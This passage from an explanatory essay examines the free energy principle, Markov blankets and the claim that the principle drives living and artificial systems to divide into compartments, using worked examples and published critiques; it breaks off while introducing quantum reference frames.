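# The free energy principle and whether it implies compartmentalisation of living and artificial systems

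## What the free energy principle says, and three claims about compartments

The free energy principle is the mathematical claim that any system that stays distinct from its surroundings can be described as minimising a statistical quantity called variational free energy. Loosely, such a system looks to an outside observer as if it were estimating what its surroundings are like and acting on the estimate. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, introduced the principle in the mid-2000s as a theory of the brain. Researchers have since applied it to immune systems, evolution, social networks and robots, and it has drawn heavy criticism.

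In 2024 Chris Fields, of the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University, published "The free energy principle induces compartmentalization" in *Biochemical and Biophysical Research Communications*. He argues that the principle drives a system to split internally into compartments that interact across boundaries. If he is right, cells have organelles for a reason far more general than their own history, and the same reasoning should apply to machines. Judging the argument takes care because writers have attached several different claims about boundaries to the principle, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

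### From the brain to every "thing"

The early theory concerned perception and action. *The Free Energy Principle* (Ramstead, 2024), an encyclopedia entry by one of Friston's regular co-authors, describes the brain in that theory as a statistical model of its world. Perceiving and learning make an animal's brain a little more like the world, while acting makes the world a little more like what the brain predicts.

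Friston had extended the principle to living things in general by 2012, in *A Free Energy Principle for Biological Systems*. The usual argument then was that a system that failed to minimise free energy would not last, because its states would scatter without limit, so organisms, which do last, must minimise it. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) conceded that this argument was somewhat tautological and reversed it. He proposed that any system that exists will appear to minimise free energy, provided that it settles into a stable long-run pattern and has a Markov blanket, a set of boundary variables that screens its inside from its outside. He thought that almost any collection of parts interacting over short distances would qualify, but that a candle flame could not have a Markov blanket, because the flow of gas from its surface destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost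 at once.

By 2019 Friston had dropped the restriction to living things. *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (Friston, 2019) offered what he jokingly called a theory of every "thing". He began by assuming that anything that exists must have internal states that are statistically separable from the states outside it. He then described things at smaller and smaller scales, from a solar system to a planet, a city, a commuter, a brain, a nerve cell and its organelles, each with a Markov blanket around it. Ramstead's list of such things includes rocks, trees and societies.

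This widening made the theory much harder to refute than a theory of the brain, because it now begins by defining what counts as a thing. An object without a Markov blanket, such as the 2013 example of a candle flame, falls outside that definition, so it isn't a counterexample.

### Surprisal and variational free energy

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability of a state under a given model. It does not measure the feeling of surprise. An outcome with probability one half has a surprisal of about 0.7, and one with probability one in a hundred has a surprisal of about 4.6. The same state can have different surprisals under different models. For example, a body temperature of 20 degrees has a very high surprisal for a healthy human and a low one for a frog, because frogs are often at 20 degrees and healthy humans never are. In Friston's usage, the model is ultimately the long-run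 distribution of the states that this kind of system and its surroundings occupy.

The long-run average of surprisal is entropy, which measures how widely a system's states are spread. A system whose surprisal is low on average therefore stays within a limited range of states, as an organism must to survive.

Computing surprisal directly is usually hopeless. Write *b* for the states at a system's boundary and η for the states of the world beyond it. To find the probability of *b*, one has to add up its probability under every possible condition of the outside world. Statisticians get round the difficulty by bringing in a guess: a probability distribution q(η) over the external states, simple enough to handle. They then work with

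F = −ln p(*b*) + D[q(η) ‖ p(η | *b*)]

where F is the variational free energy. The first term is the surprisal. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the guess q and the posterior, which is the distribution over external states that Bayes' rule gives once *b* is known. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the guess and the posterior coincide. F therefore never falls below the surprisal, and it equals the surprisal when the guess is perfect.

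Written like that, the formula still contains the quantity that nobody can compute. The arrangement in Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith (2024), *Making the Thermodynamic Cost of Active Inference Explicit*, gets rid of it:

F = D[q(η) ‖ p(η)] − E[ln p(*b* | η)]

The first term is the gap between the guess and what the model predicted before *b* arrived. The second is the average log-probability of *b* if the guess is right, so a guess that accounts well for *b* lowers F. Neither term requires a sum over every possible world. Machine-learning engineers minimise the same quantity, for the same reason, when they train some kinds of generative model.

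Unlike the free energy described so far, thermodynamic free energy is energy in joules that is available to do work. An animal gets it from food and a computer gets it from electrical power. Fields and his two co-authors wrote their paper largely because the literature on the principle tends to leave thermodynamic free energy implicit, and his case for compartments depends on it.

### Markov blankets, steady states and active inference

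A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables on one side statistically independent of those on the other. For example, a grandparent's version of a gene helps predict a grandchild's, but once a geneticist knows which versions both parents carry, the grandparents' versions don't improve the prediction. The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the term in 1988 for networks of variables in statistics, and Friston adopted it to describe the boundaries of physical things.

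Friston sorts the states of the world into four kinds. Internal states belong to the system's inside and external states to its environment. The blanket between them consists of sensory states, which internal states do not directly influence, and active states, which external states do not directly influence. Influence runs in a loop: the environment changes the sensory states, which change the internal states, which change the active states, which change the environment. In a cell, he takes the sensory states to be those of the membrane's surface, and the active states to be those of structures such as the actin filaments beneath it, which are part of the cell's internal scaffolding.

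This picture combines influence (which variables act directly on which) with information (what an observer can learn about some variables from others). *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics* (2020) defines the blanket by missing influences, and statistical independence is supposed to follow from them. Whether it does is a mathematical question, and the answer is less obvious than it looks.

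The classical form of the principle also requires a steady state, in which a system's states change but their probabilities don't. A resting heart keeps moving, but the share of time it spends in each phase of its beat stays much the same from hour to hour. In 2013, Friston assumed a strong version called ergodicity, in which the fraction of time a system spends in a state equals the probability of finding it there. Organisms are far from thermal equilibrium and maintain their pattern only while energy flows through them.

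Active inference describes perception and action as two ways of reducing variational free energy. Perception changes the internal states, and with them the guess, to reduce the divergence in the first formula. Action changes what reaches the senses, so it can lower the surprisal itself. For example, a person who feels cold may revise an estimate of the room's temperature or get up and shut the window.

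Newcomers to the free energy principle often object that an animal that minimises surprise would shut itself in a dark room and stay there. Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith reply that it would starve. An animal has to keep up its supply of thermodynamic free energy, so it cannot reduce its uncertainty just by cutting off its input. The reply works, but only because it adds a fact about the animal's needs that the instruction to minimise surprise does not contain.

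### A worked example with three variables

A small case shows where the talk of inference comes from. Take one external variable η, one blanket variable *b* and one internal variable μ. All three have a mean of zero and a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. A Gaussian of this kind has a precision matrix, the inverse of the table of variances and covariances. Let its rows, in the order external, blanket, internal, be

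(2, −1, 0)
(−1, 3, −1)
(0, −1, 2)

In a Gaussian distribution, a zero in the precision matrix means that the two corresponding variables are independent given all the others. The zeros in the corners of this matrix therefore mean that η and μ are independent given *b*, so *b* is a Markov blanket between them.

They are not independent otherwise. Inverting the matrix gives the covariances, which are one eighth of

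(5, 2, 1)
(2, 4, 2)
(1, 2, 5)

The external variable η and the internal variable μ have a covariance of 1/8 and a correlation of 0.2, so an observer who saw only μ would learn a little about η. Given *b*, the average of η is its covariance with *b* divided by the variance of *b*, times *b*, which is (2/8) ÷ (4/8) × *b*, or *b*/2. The same calculation for μ also gives *b*/2. The remaining covariance between η and μ is 1/8 − (2/8 × 2/8) ÷ (4/8), which is zero.

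So for each value of the blanket, the average internal state equals the average external state, although neither acts directly on the other. If *b* is 1, both average one half, and if *b* is −3, both average minus one and a half. Someone who knows only the average internal state therefore has the best estimate of the external one. The inference reading starts from this match, since one may treat the average internal state as encoding a belief about the outside. The averages are exactly equal because of the symmetry of the numbers. With a different matrix of the same pattern, one average would be a fixed multiple of the other, and the estimate would require a conversion factor. The two states track each other only on average, because on any single occasion μ and η scatter independently around *b*/2, each with a variance of one half.

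The free energy formula fits the example neatly. The blanket variable has a variance of one half, so its surprisal is *b*² plus a constant of about 0.57. Let the guess q be a Gaussian with mean *m* and the correct variance of one half. The divergence is then (*m* − *b*/2)², and

F = *b*² + 0.57 + (*m* − *b*/2)²

When *b* is 1 and the guess is 0, F is 1.82. Perception can lower F by changing the guess. The best guess, one half, brings F down to 1.57, which is exactly the surprisal. Lowering F further requires action to change *b*. If *b* moved to 0 and the guess were updated accordingly, F would drop to 0.57.

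The example does not involve time, so nothing in it perceives or acts, and its blanket is a single variable with no division into sensory and active parts. Three beads in a row in a warm fluid can have the same distribution. A spring ties each bead to its own resting place, and identical springs join neighbouring beads. In suitable units, the beads' positions fluctuate according to the matrix above. Given the position of the middle bead, the average position of the last bead tracks that of the first, but this is no reason to think that the last bead has beliefs about the first.

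Defenders of the principle accept this. Friston wrote in 2013 that internal states "will appear to" engage in Bayesian inference. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2024), in *An approach to non-equilibrium statistical physics using variational Bayesian inference*, treat the language of inference as a useful fiction: a system can conform to the principle without literally inferring anything. To extend the static example to a moving system, they and others derive its behaviour from equations of motion. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, trace this derivation from random dynamics to what they call a Bayesian mechanics.

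### A principle and the models built with it

The free energy principle is conditional. If a Markov blanket separates a system from its environment, and the two behave in ways that preserve the separation over the period of interest, then one can describe the system's internal and active states as minimising variational free energy. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience* (Fields, Albarracin and colleagues, 2025), which Friston co-authored, says explicitly that one can divide the world into a thing and its environment only where both have such boundaries and keep them. One has to find out separately whether a given cell, company or computer program meets these conditions.

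The principle's conditional form is also why its defenders say no experiment could refute it. Ramstead compares it with calculus, arguing that it is mathematical reasoning and no more open to empirical falsification than other mathematics. Fields, Albarracin and colleagues compare it with the principle of least action, from which physicists derive equations of motion. To use that principle to predict a pendulum's motion, a physicist must first write down the pendulum's energies. Similarly, a researcher using the free energy principle must specify a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over the system's states and the external states that affect it. The model yields predictions that experiments can refute.

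Ramstead's example of such a test is a 2023 experiment by Takuya Isomura and colleagues on networks of living neurons grown in the laboratory. The paper's title describes it as an "experimental validation of the free-energy principle". By the defenders' own account, the title overstates the result, because the experiment could refute only a particular model of those neurons. If the neurons had behaved differently, the researchers would have changed the model and kept the principle.

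This is acceptable, because nobody expects an experiment to refute a theorem. But if the principle is compatible with whatever a system does, it cannot by itself predict that a system will repair its boundary or grow compartments. Any such prediction needs further premises about the system, and the evidence has to bear on those premises. Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith write that the quantum version of the principle they use states a "truism", that distinguishable systems must remain unentangled, meaning that each must keep a state of its own.

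### Three claims about boundaries

A cell illustrates three claims that writers on the free energy principle tend to conflate. It has an inside and an outside. It repairs its membrane when the membrane tears. If it comes from an animal or a plant, it also usually contains organelles, such as mitochondria, that have their own membranes.

The boundary claim is that every distinct thing has a Markov blanket. For a cell, this means that some set of variables, probably at or near the membrane, screens the cell's chemistry from the chemistry around it. Friston's 2019 monograph treats the claim as an assumption about what existing involves. The claim is harmless as a definition, but it may be false of actual cells, flames and software, and the blanket may not lie where a biologist would draw the edge. Fields, Albarracin and colleagues warn that these boundaries lie in a space of states and in general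 do not coincide with a membrane or a skin.

The formation claim is that systems obeying the principle build and repair their boundaries. Friston's 2013 lemma suggests this but doesn't establish it. Under the lemma, any ergodic system with a Markov blanket "will appear to actively maintain its structural and dynamical integrity", and Friston counts autopoiesis, a system's production of its own components and boundary, among the marks of such systems. The lemma assumes the blanket, so it can show how a system behaves while that boundary lasts, but not where the boundary came from. For that, Friston separately offered an argument from short-range forces and a computer simulation of a primordial soup. Nor does appearing to maintain integrity imply repair, since a pebble can stay intact for centuries without repairing itself.

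The division claim is that the principle drives a system to split internally into interacting compartments, as a cell with organelles has done. Fields made this claim in 2024. It grew out of *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems* (2021), in which Fields, Friston, James Glazebrook and Michael Levin rebuilt the principle in the language of quantum information theory. Their version treats a system as a thing that measures and acts on its environment through a boundary, using physical standards of measurement. It drops the earlier assumptions that a system sits in a ready-made space and time and that the randomness acting on it is the same for every observer. Fields later argued that a system short of energy cannot run all its measurements together, and that those it cannot run together have to take place in separate parts.

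Because of this ancestry, support for Friston's version of the principle does not automatically extend to Fields's. Guénin--Carlut (2026), in *A Tale of Two Principles*, treats the two as distinct but complementary. On this reading, Friston's version describes how an organism behaves within a given space of variables, while Fields's describes how it comes to have those variables.

One of the three claims can be true of a thing when another is false. The pebble has an edge under the boundary claim but cannot repair it. A mature human red blood cell keeps its membrane working for about four months without a nucleus or mitochondria, so maintaining an outer boundary does not require organelles. A house is divided into rooms, but people built the walls.

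The division claim is especially easy to confuse with an older and weaker idea, nested blankets. Friston expresses this idea in his descent from solar system to organelle. *Answering Schrödinger's question* (Ramstead, Badcock and Friston, 2018) also describes living systems as blankets within blankets, with each level depending on the levels above and below it. Both accounts describe systems that already have parts. They apply the boundary claim again at a smaller scale, where a mitochondrion has a blanket if it is a distinct thing. Neither explains why a system without parts should acquire any.

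The quantum version also allows a weak claim to be mistaken for a stronger one. Fields, Albarracin and colleagues cite the 2024 paper for the point that the principle induces boundaries between any systems that are not entangled, and they conclude that every system with distinct, mutually independent components must have internal boundaries. This is nearly true by definition, since components without boundaries between them would not be distinct. The stronger and more interesting version of the division claim is that a system which could have remained in one piece will come under pressure to divide. This version rests on the premise that supplies of thermodynamic free energy are limited. Fields and his co-authors regard the need for such supplies as built into the principle, though often left unstated. But how limited the supply is, and what a system does when it runs short, depend on the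 particular system and are not part of the principle's "if … then" statement.

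## Whether the mathematics delivers a boundary or assumes one

In 2013, Friston tried to derive boundaries from short-range forces instead of assuming them. He argued that distant parts have no direct influence on one another, so a Markov blanket should separate them. If he was right, the boundary claim would follow from ordinary physics, and the principle would apply to almost everything without further checking. The mathematics does not support the inference as he first drew it. His critics and colleagues have since worked out when it holds, and the successful repairs change what the boundary claim means.

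### The classical derivation in order

The derivation begins with a Langevin equation, the standard description in physics of something that moves under regular forces while random knocks disturb it:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Here x stands for all the variables of the system and its environment. The flow f(x) is the regular part of the motion, and ω is the random part. For a pollen grain in a slow stream, f describes the current and ω describes the knocks from water molecules. Nothing in the equation separates the system from its environment.

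Friston next assumes a steady state, and with it a fixed probability density p(x). This already excludes some systems, such as a gas that keeps spreading into empty space. The surprisal of a state under this density is h(x) = −ln p(x). We can picture h as the height of a landscape, with common states in the valleys and rare ones on the peaks.

The third step splits the flow in two:

f(x) = −Γ∇h(x) + Q∇h(x)

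Here ∇h is the uphill slope of the landscape, and Γ measures the strength of the random fluctuations. The first term, the dissipative part of the flow, points downhill and offsets the spreading that the fluctuations cause. In the second term, Q is an antisymmetric matrix, meaning that exchanging its rows and columns reverses every sign. As a result, this part of the flow, called the solenoidal flow, runs along the contours of the landscape and leaves the density unchanged. It reflects the forces that keep a system away from thermal equilibrium, so a theory of living things can't leave it out. The formula is exact when Γ and Q are constant, as they are in linear systems, and otherwise needs correction terms.

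A steadily stirred cup of coffee could satisfy the first three steps. The boundary enters at the fourth, when the theorist sorts the variables into external (η), sensory (s), active (a) and internal (μ) and restricts which variables the flow of each can depend on. The flow of η and s may depend on η, s and a, but not on μ. The flow of a and μ may depend on s, a and μ, but not on η. This is a stipulation, since the first three steps do not imply that any such sorting exists.

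Friston's 2013 paper treated this pattern of missing links as a Markov blanket. Some of his later papers instead defined the blanket by statistical independence in the steady-state density. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) pointed out that these conditions are different and that nobody had established how they were related.

The fifth step connects the inside with the outside. Each blanket state has a most likely internal state and a most likely external state. If no two blanket states share a most likely internal state, a function σ maps each most likely internal state to the corresponding external one. In the example of the three beads, both averages were *b*/2, so σ left the number unchanged.

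In the last step, the theorist treats the internal state as the parameter of a guess about the external states, writes down the free energy of that guess, and argues that the internal states follow a gradient descent on it. In *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2025) stipulate that the divergence between the guess and the posterior is zero. Free energy then equals surprisal, so descent on free energy is the same as descent on surprisal. They call the move "seemingly vacuous" and defend it for the interpretations it makes possible.

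### A chain with no direct link and no blanket

If missing links guaranteed statistical independence, the stipulation in the fourth step would be a mild one, because missing links are common. A chain of three variables shows that they don't. The external variable drives the blanket variable, which drives the internal variable:

dη/dt = −η + noise
d*b*/dt = −*b* + η + noise
dμ/dt = −μ + *b* + noise

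Each variable decays at a rate of 1, each link has a strength of 1, and the three noises are independent with a diffusion of 1. Neither η nor μ appears in the other's equation.

In a steady state the covariances have stopped changing, which is enough to determine them. The covariance of η and *b*, for example, decays at a rate of 2 (1 from each variable's own decay), while the variance of η, which is 1, feeds it. It therefore settles at one half. The same reasoning gives the whole table, in the order external, blanket, internal:

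(1, 0.5, 0.25)
(0.5, 1.5, 0.875)
(0.25, 0.875, 1.875)

The covariance that remains between η and μ once *b* is known is

0.25 − (0.5 × 0.875) ÷ 1.5 = −1/24

For *b* to be a blanket, the correlation between μ and η given *b* would have to be zero. It is about −0.04, compared with 0.18 when one ignores *b*. The remaining correlation arises because μ follows *b* with a delay. If *b* is at zero now and μ is high, *b* was probably high a moment ago and has since fallen. Since *b* falls faster when η is low, μ carries some information about η that the present value of *b* does not.

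Splitting the flow into dissipative and circulating parts shows how η and μ can be statistically linked even though μ has no direct effect on η. In this chain, the dissipative part pushes η by about −0.037 for each unit of μ, and the circulating part cancels this with a push of +0.037. But the dissipative push is proportional to the entry of the precision matrix that must be zero for a blanket, so that entry is not zero here. The three beads had no circulating flow, because a spring pulls equally on both its ends, so there the missing link did come with a zero in the precision matrix.

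The fifth step of the derivation still works in the chain. Given *b*, the average of η is *b*/3 and the average of μ is 7*b*/12, so multiplying the internal average by 4/7 gives the external one. The inside therefore "tracks" the outside on average, even though there is no blanket between them. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) showed that almost any set of variables in a linear system can mediate such a match, provided that certain covariance matrices have inverses. The match is therefore not evidence of a boundary.

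### Counterexamples and the replies to them

The leak can also occur in the full arrangement of sensory and active states, which, unlike the chain, has feedback and more than one blanket variable. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai give a counterexample with one variable of each of the four kinds. Every variable decays at a rate of 1, and every influence between variables that Friston's sorting permits has a strength of −2/3. The entry of the precision matrix for the external and internal variables is −12/85. Given the sensory and active states, these two variables therefore have a correlation of about 0.15, roughly four times the size of the leak in the chain.

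They also found the reverse case, a second system in which external and internal variables act on each other directly, with a strength of about −0.08, yet are exactly independent given the other two. Missing links are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a blanket.

Other results in their paper count against the inference reading more than against the boundary. One uses a chain of four variables in which neighbours influence each other equally and both kinds of blanket are present. The correct estimate of the external variable is half the sensory variable. Biehl and colleagues show that one can fix the guess at any value, say 10, and still write the flow of the internal and active states in terms of a free energy. This works because the error in the guess depends only on the sensory state, so it does not change with the internal or active states. When the sensory state is 0, the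 divergence between this guess and the correct one is 50. Being able to write a flow as descent on a free energy therefore does not show that the internal states encode a good estimate.

Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied in 2021 in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*. According to Aguilera and colleagues, the reply restricts the claim to systems with no circulating flow between the internal and active states on one side and the external and sensory states on the other, and these systems perform inference only on average. The newer versions of the theory also attach the guess to the most likely internal state given the blanket, rather than to the actual one. Biehl and colleagues accept that this avoids their objections to the 2013 lemma, but add that the most likely internal state is a function of the blanket state, so it cannot hold more information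 about the outside than the blanket does.

Restricting the circulating flow helps, but does not guarantee a blanket. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, derived the exact condition for systems with a Gaussian steady state. Even when no circulating flow crosses between the two sides, a blanket appears only if a particular matrix product is zero. One factor is the circulating flow between external and sensory states, and the other is the statistical dependence between sensory and internal states given the rest. The condition holds automatically if there is no circulating flow between different groups of variables. Both researchers work on the principle, and Da Costa co-wrote the 2021 reply, but they agree with the critics that causal links have no straightforward relationship to blankets.

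Aguilera and colleagues asked how often the conditions hold. They studied linear systems with weak links and uniform noise, which are about the simplest systems that can be out of equilibrium, and expanded the precision matrix in powers of the link strength. The blanket holds to first order, but it fails to second order, unless terms happen to cancel, whenever the outside and the inside both respond to the same sensory state or the same active state. Real sensors often affect both sides in this way. For example, a receptor may take a hormone molecule out of the surrounding fluid while signalling to the cell's interior. The blanket still holds to second order in some systems, including one-way loops and a four-part line running from external to sensory to active to internal. Even these lose the exact blanket when the links are strong, unless the links are perfectly symmetric.

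Requiring circulating flow to stay inside each of the four groups is even more restrictive. In these systems, it allows only the four-part line with equal influence in both directions along every link. The environment must then respond to the sensor exactly as strongly as the sensor responds to the environment, and the sensory states cannot act directly on the internal states. Biehl and colleagues had already doubted whether "sensory" and "active" mean much in such an arrangement. The favourable cases leave out what biologists most want to describe, since cells pump ions one way and animals take in more information than they give back.

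Aguilera and colleagues also object that the last step of the derivation describes the average rate of change for a fixed blanket state, although the blanket does not stay fixed. The beads show the problem even though their blanket is exact and their links are symmetric. The flow of the internal bead is −2μ + *b*. Given *b*, the average of μ is *b*/2, so the average flow is zero and free energy descent predicts no movement. But the middle bead drifts back towards its resting place at an average rate of −2*b*, so the average internal state, *b*/2, changes at −*b*. In a two-variable example of their own, they found that the actual flow spirals in towards a resting point while the average flow points away from it. Restricting the claim to "inference on average" therefore protects the mathematics, but the restricted claim is of little use for predicting what a particular system will do.

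*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) extends the doubts about blankets to two standard nonequilibrium models. How much weight such examples deserve depends on which systems one considers typical. Heins and Da Costa argue that nobody can call blankets "rare" among linear systems without first specifying how likely each pattern of links is. A cell has far more than four variables, and most of them do not interact directly with one another.

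### Large systems and approximate blankets

Heins and Da Costa argue that a blanket is more likely in a larger system. A blanket requires that when two lists of numbers are multiplied entry by entry, the products add up to zero. If all interactions are local, both lists consist mostly of zeros, and in a large system their few nonzero entries will probably fall in different places, making every product zero. With three nonzero entries placed at random in each list, the chance that none coincide is about 29 per cent for lists of length 10, 91 per cent for length 100 and 99 per cent for length 1,000.

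The weak point is "at random", because the variables on either side of a membrane are the ones most likely to share neighbours. If we extend the three-variable chain with a million variables downstream of μ, each driving the next and none acting back on η, *b* or μ, the covariance of η and μ given *b* remains −1/24. The system is then large and its links are few and local, but *b* is still not an exact blanket. A result that holds for nearly all systems of some class may fail for this one, and it may also fail for organisms, because they are not random draws from a class of equations.

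Defenders have nevertheless made strong claims on this basis. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) maintains that "essentially all physical systems feature Markov blankets", and that blankets are rare only in small systems. The sparse coupling conjecture states that every sufficiently large system with few enough links has a blanket, and the paper treats this as proven for a very general class of systems. Da Costa's doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2023), is more cautious, still calling it a conjecture and crediting earlier work with "partial demonstrations".

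Much of the difference depends on what counts as a blanket. Dalton Sakthivadivel's work on systems with many dimensions relaxes the definition. *One person's modus ponens* (2022), a defence of the principle, describes the resulting "soft blankets", which do not completely seal off the inside. A "blanket index" measures how far a system is from a perfect blanket and is zero when the blanket is exact. The paper responds to Raja and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that some interesting systems have no Markov blankets and so fall outside the principle. It accepts that systems without blankets would fall outside the principle, but denies that these systems lack them.

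The chain shows why soft blankets are a sensible idea. If both links have strength *c* instead of 1, the covariance that leaks past *b* is −*c*⁴/(16 + 8*c*²), which is −1/288 at a strength of one half and about −0.000006 at one tenth. A thicker boundary also shrinks the leak. With two blanket variables in series and all links at strength 1, it goes from about −0.042 to about −0.014. A biologist could ignore leaks of this size for most practical purposes.

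But an approximate blanket is a matter of degree. The claim that every distinct thing has a Markov blanket becomes the claim that every distinct thing is screened from its surroundings to some extent, and someone then has to decide how much screening is enough. Weak interaction alone can produce an approximate blanket. Two clocks in neighbouring houses barely affect each other, so almost any variable between them qualifies, whether or not it belongs to anything we would call a boundary. Conclusions drawn from an exact blanket also need to be checked again for an approximate one, because an error that is tiny at one moment may accumulate in a prediction over a long period.

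### Blankets over whole histories

The better repair is to assume that the observer knows the whole history of *b*, not just its present value. In the chain, the present value fails to screen off η from μ because μ also carries information about *b*'s past. Solving the third equation shows that μ is a weighted sum of the past values of *b*, with recent values counting more, plus the effect of μ's own noise. The observer can calculate the sum from *b*'s history, and the noise is independent of η. Knowing μ therefore adds nothing to what *b*'s history reveals about η, at any time.

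This is a Markov blanket over paths, where a path is the sequence of states that a variable goes through over a period. Da Costa writes in his thesis that it has become clear since 2021 that this is the proper way to define a boundary. His earlier definition, in a paper with Friston and others, used states at a single time. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (*Physics Reports*, 2023), which the thesis adapts, defines the boundary by paths.

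The same reasoning covers the full arrangement of four kinds of variable. Over a very short time step, the next value of each variable depends on the present values of the variables that influence it and on its own noise. The probability of a complete history is the product of the probabilities of each variable's next value at every step, given the present values. No factor in this product contains both external and internal states, because the fourth step of the derivation sorted the variables so that sensory states do not respond to internal ones and active states do not respond to external ones. Once the histories of the sensory and active states are fixed, the product therefore separates into an external part and an internal part, which makes the external and internal histories independent given the sensory and active ones.

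The result also requires the random fluctuations acting on different variables to be independent. Either the two sides must start out independent given the blanket, or the record must reach back far enough that the start doesn't matter. The result does not require a steady state, weak links or a large number of variables, and it holds even with circulating flow.

It does require sensory states to be separate from active states, a distinction that had looked like a choice of labels. If a single blanket variable responded to both η and μ, anyone who saw it rise and knew that η was low would conclude that μ was probably high. Knowing the blanket's history would then create a dependence between inside and outside instead of removing one.

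Friston's original intuition was close to right, since missing links do produce a blanket, but it is a blanket over paths, the histories of states. This weakens the inference reading, because the three-bead picture, in which the present state of the blanket fixes the best estimate of the outside, no longer applies in general. To get a blanket over states, defenders again need the sparse coupling conjecture, which Da Costa states as the claim that a blanket over paths implies a blanket over states in large and sufficiently nonlinear systems. He says that this implication always holds for systems whose random fluctuations vary smoothly in time, if the description includes their rates of change as well as their positions. The implication fails for the chain, because its noise varies abruptly.

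### Boundaries that move

All of this assumes that a fixed list of variables makes up the blanket. But a candle flame continuously replaces its gas, and an animal moves and exchanges matter with its surroundings, so a list that describes the edge of either one now will soon stop describing it. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), by Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead, acknowledges that critics' proposed counterexamples tended to have "mobile or wandering boundaries". It attributes the problem to the earlier literature's focus on static blankets and offers a method for finding moving ones in data. If a blanket can consist of different molecules from one moment to the next, the flame that Friston excluded in 2013 might have a blanket after all.

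The method offers a way to look for a boundary instead of drawing one, which the derivation lacked. The theory still assumes that a boundary exists, because the method fits the data with simplified dynamics that already have a blanket structure. A program that can only sort material into an object, a boundary and an environment will return some boundary even for a featureless fluid. Evidence for a blanket would come from testing whether a model with one predicts new observations better than an equally flexible model without one. Such a test could come out against a blanket, and it would turn the boundary claim into an empirical question about particular systems.

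### What is left of the boundary claim

Friston's 2013 derivation assumes the boundary instead of establishing it, and the argument meant to derive one from short-range forces does not yield an exact blanket over states. The mathematics does support a conditional result. If the variables can be sorted so that inside and outside do not act on each other directly, no blanket variable takes direct input from both, and the fluctuations are independent, then inside and outside are statistically independent given the history of the blanket. Whether a system meets those conditions depends partly on which variables the modeller includes, since leaving out a shared influence such as temperature makes the fluctuations on the two sides correlated.

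The conditional result also holds for too many boundaries to single out things. In a chain of ten variables, each driving the next, any of the eight in the middle is a blanket over paths, and the mathematics gives no reason to choose one over another. Similarly, if seawater is described by its density and velocity at each place, a thin layer around any cubic metre in open water comes close to meeting the conditions, because neighbouring regions act on each other only where they touch. A fish therefore has a blanket on this account, but the cubic metre of sea beside it very nearly has one too. A biologist who wants to count the fish and not the water needs a further criterion, such as whether the system does anything to keep its boundary in place.

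## Why an energy budget would divide a system's boundary

Fields starts with a system that already has a boundary, whereas Friston tried to derive one, and considers what must cross it. A living thing takes in fuel as well as information about its surroundings, and it gives off heat. Fields argues that a system does better when information and fuel cross at different parts of its boundary. This is the first half of his case for the division claim, and a further argument leads from a divided boundary to separate compartments inside. The argument here is reconstructed from the companion papers he wrote with colleagues between 2021 and 2025, not from the 2024 article itself.

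### A boundary made of bits

The quantum version of the principle starts with an isolated whole, which exchanges nothing with anything outside it. The theorist splits this whole into a system and its environment, so the environment is everything the system could interact with.

The simplest object in quantum theory is a qubit, which gives one of two results when measured. An electron's spin is an example, because measuring it along any direction gives either up or down. Two qubits can be entangled, meaning that the pair has a definite state but neither qubit has one of its own. Physicists can prepare two electrons so that measuring both along the same direction, whichever direction they choose, always gives opposite spins. No separate description of each electron accounts for this.

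Entanglement comes in degrees. One can write the joint state of two things as a combination of matched pairs, each consisting of a state of the first thing and a state of the second. If p_i is the weight of pair i, the entanglement entropy in bits is

S = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

With a single pair, the entropy is zero and each thing has its own state. Two pairs of equal weight give 1 bit, the maximum for two qubits, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.47 bits.

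In the quantum version, the truism that distinguishable systems stay unentangled means that this entropy must be zero between a system and its environment. The absence of entanglement takes the place of the Markov blanket's conditional independence. Like an exact blanket, zero entropy is an idealisation. *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems* relies on an approximation that holds if the interaction between system and environment is weak compared with the interactions within each, and if the period of interest is short compared with the time they take to become entangled.

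According to the same paper, the dynamics of an isolated whole push its parts towards maximum entanglement over longer periods, as does the free energy principle taken to its limit. The principle therefore doesn't guarantee that a boundary will last. Anything it implies about how a boundary divides can apply only while the boundary exists.

Everything that passes between system and environment crosses this boundary. Fields and his colleagues borrow the holographic principle from physics, according to which an outside observer can learn no more about a system than the information that crosses its boundary. For a finite system, this information is a finite number of bits, N. They picture the boundary as an array of N qubits that belongs to neither side. Each side in turn sets the qubits and the other reads them, so an action by one side is a sensation for the other.

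The array is a theoretical construct. It holds every classical record, including the system's own memories, because definite bits exist nowhere else in the model. A memory stored in nerve cells deep inside the skull would therefore count as part of the brain's boundary.

### Reference frames and sectors

A system needs a standard for interpreting the bits on its boundary. In Fields's work, a quantum reference frame is a physical process by which a system measures and sets one kind of quantity on its boundary. Metre sticks, clocks and gyroscopes are laboratory examples. But a metre stick is useless to an observer who can't process information about length, so Fields includes the observer's internal process in the reference frame. A description in words cannot replace such a standard. For example, two people who share only a telephone line cannot agree on a direction in space unless both can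 refer to a common object, such as a star.

Mismatched frames produce noise. Suppose the environment sets a qubit to "up" along its own axis. A system that measures along the same axis always gets "up". If its axis is tilted by 60 degrees, it gets "up" three times in four, and at 90 degrees it gets "up" half the time. The system cannot distinguish this noise from any other.

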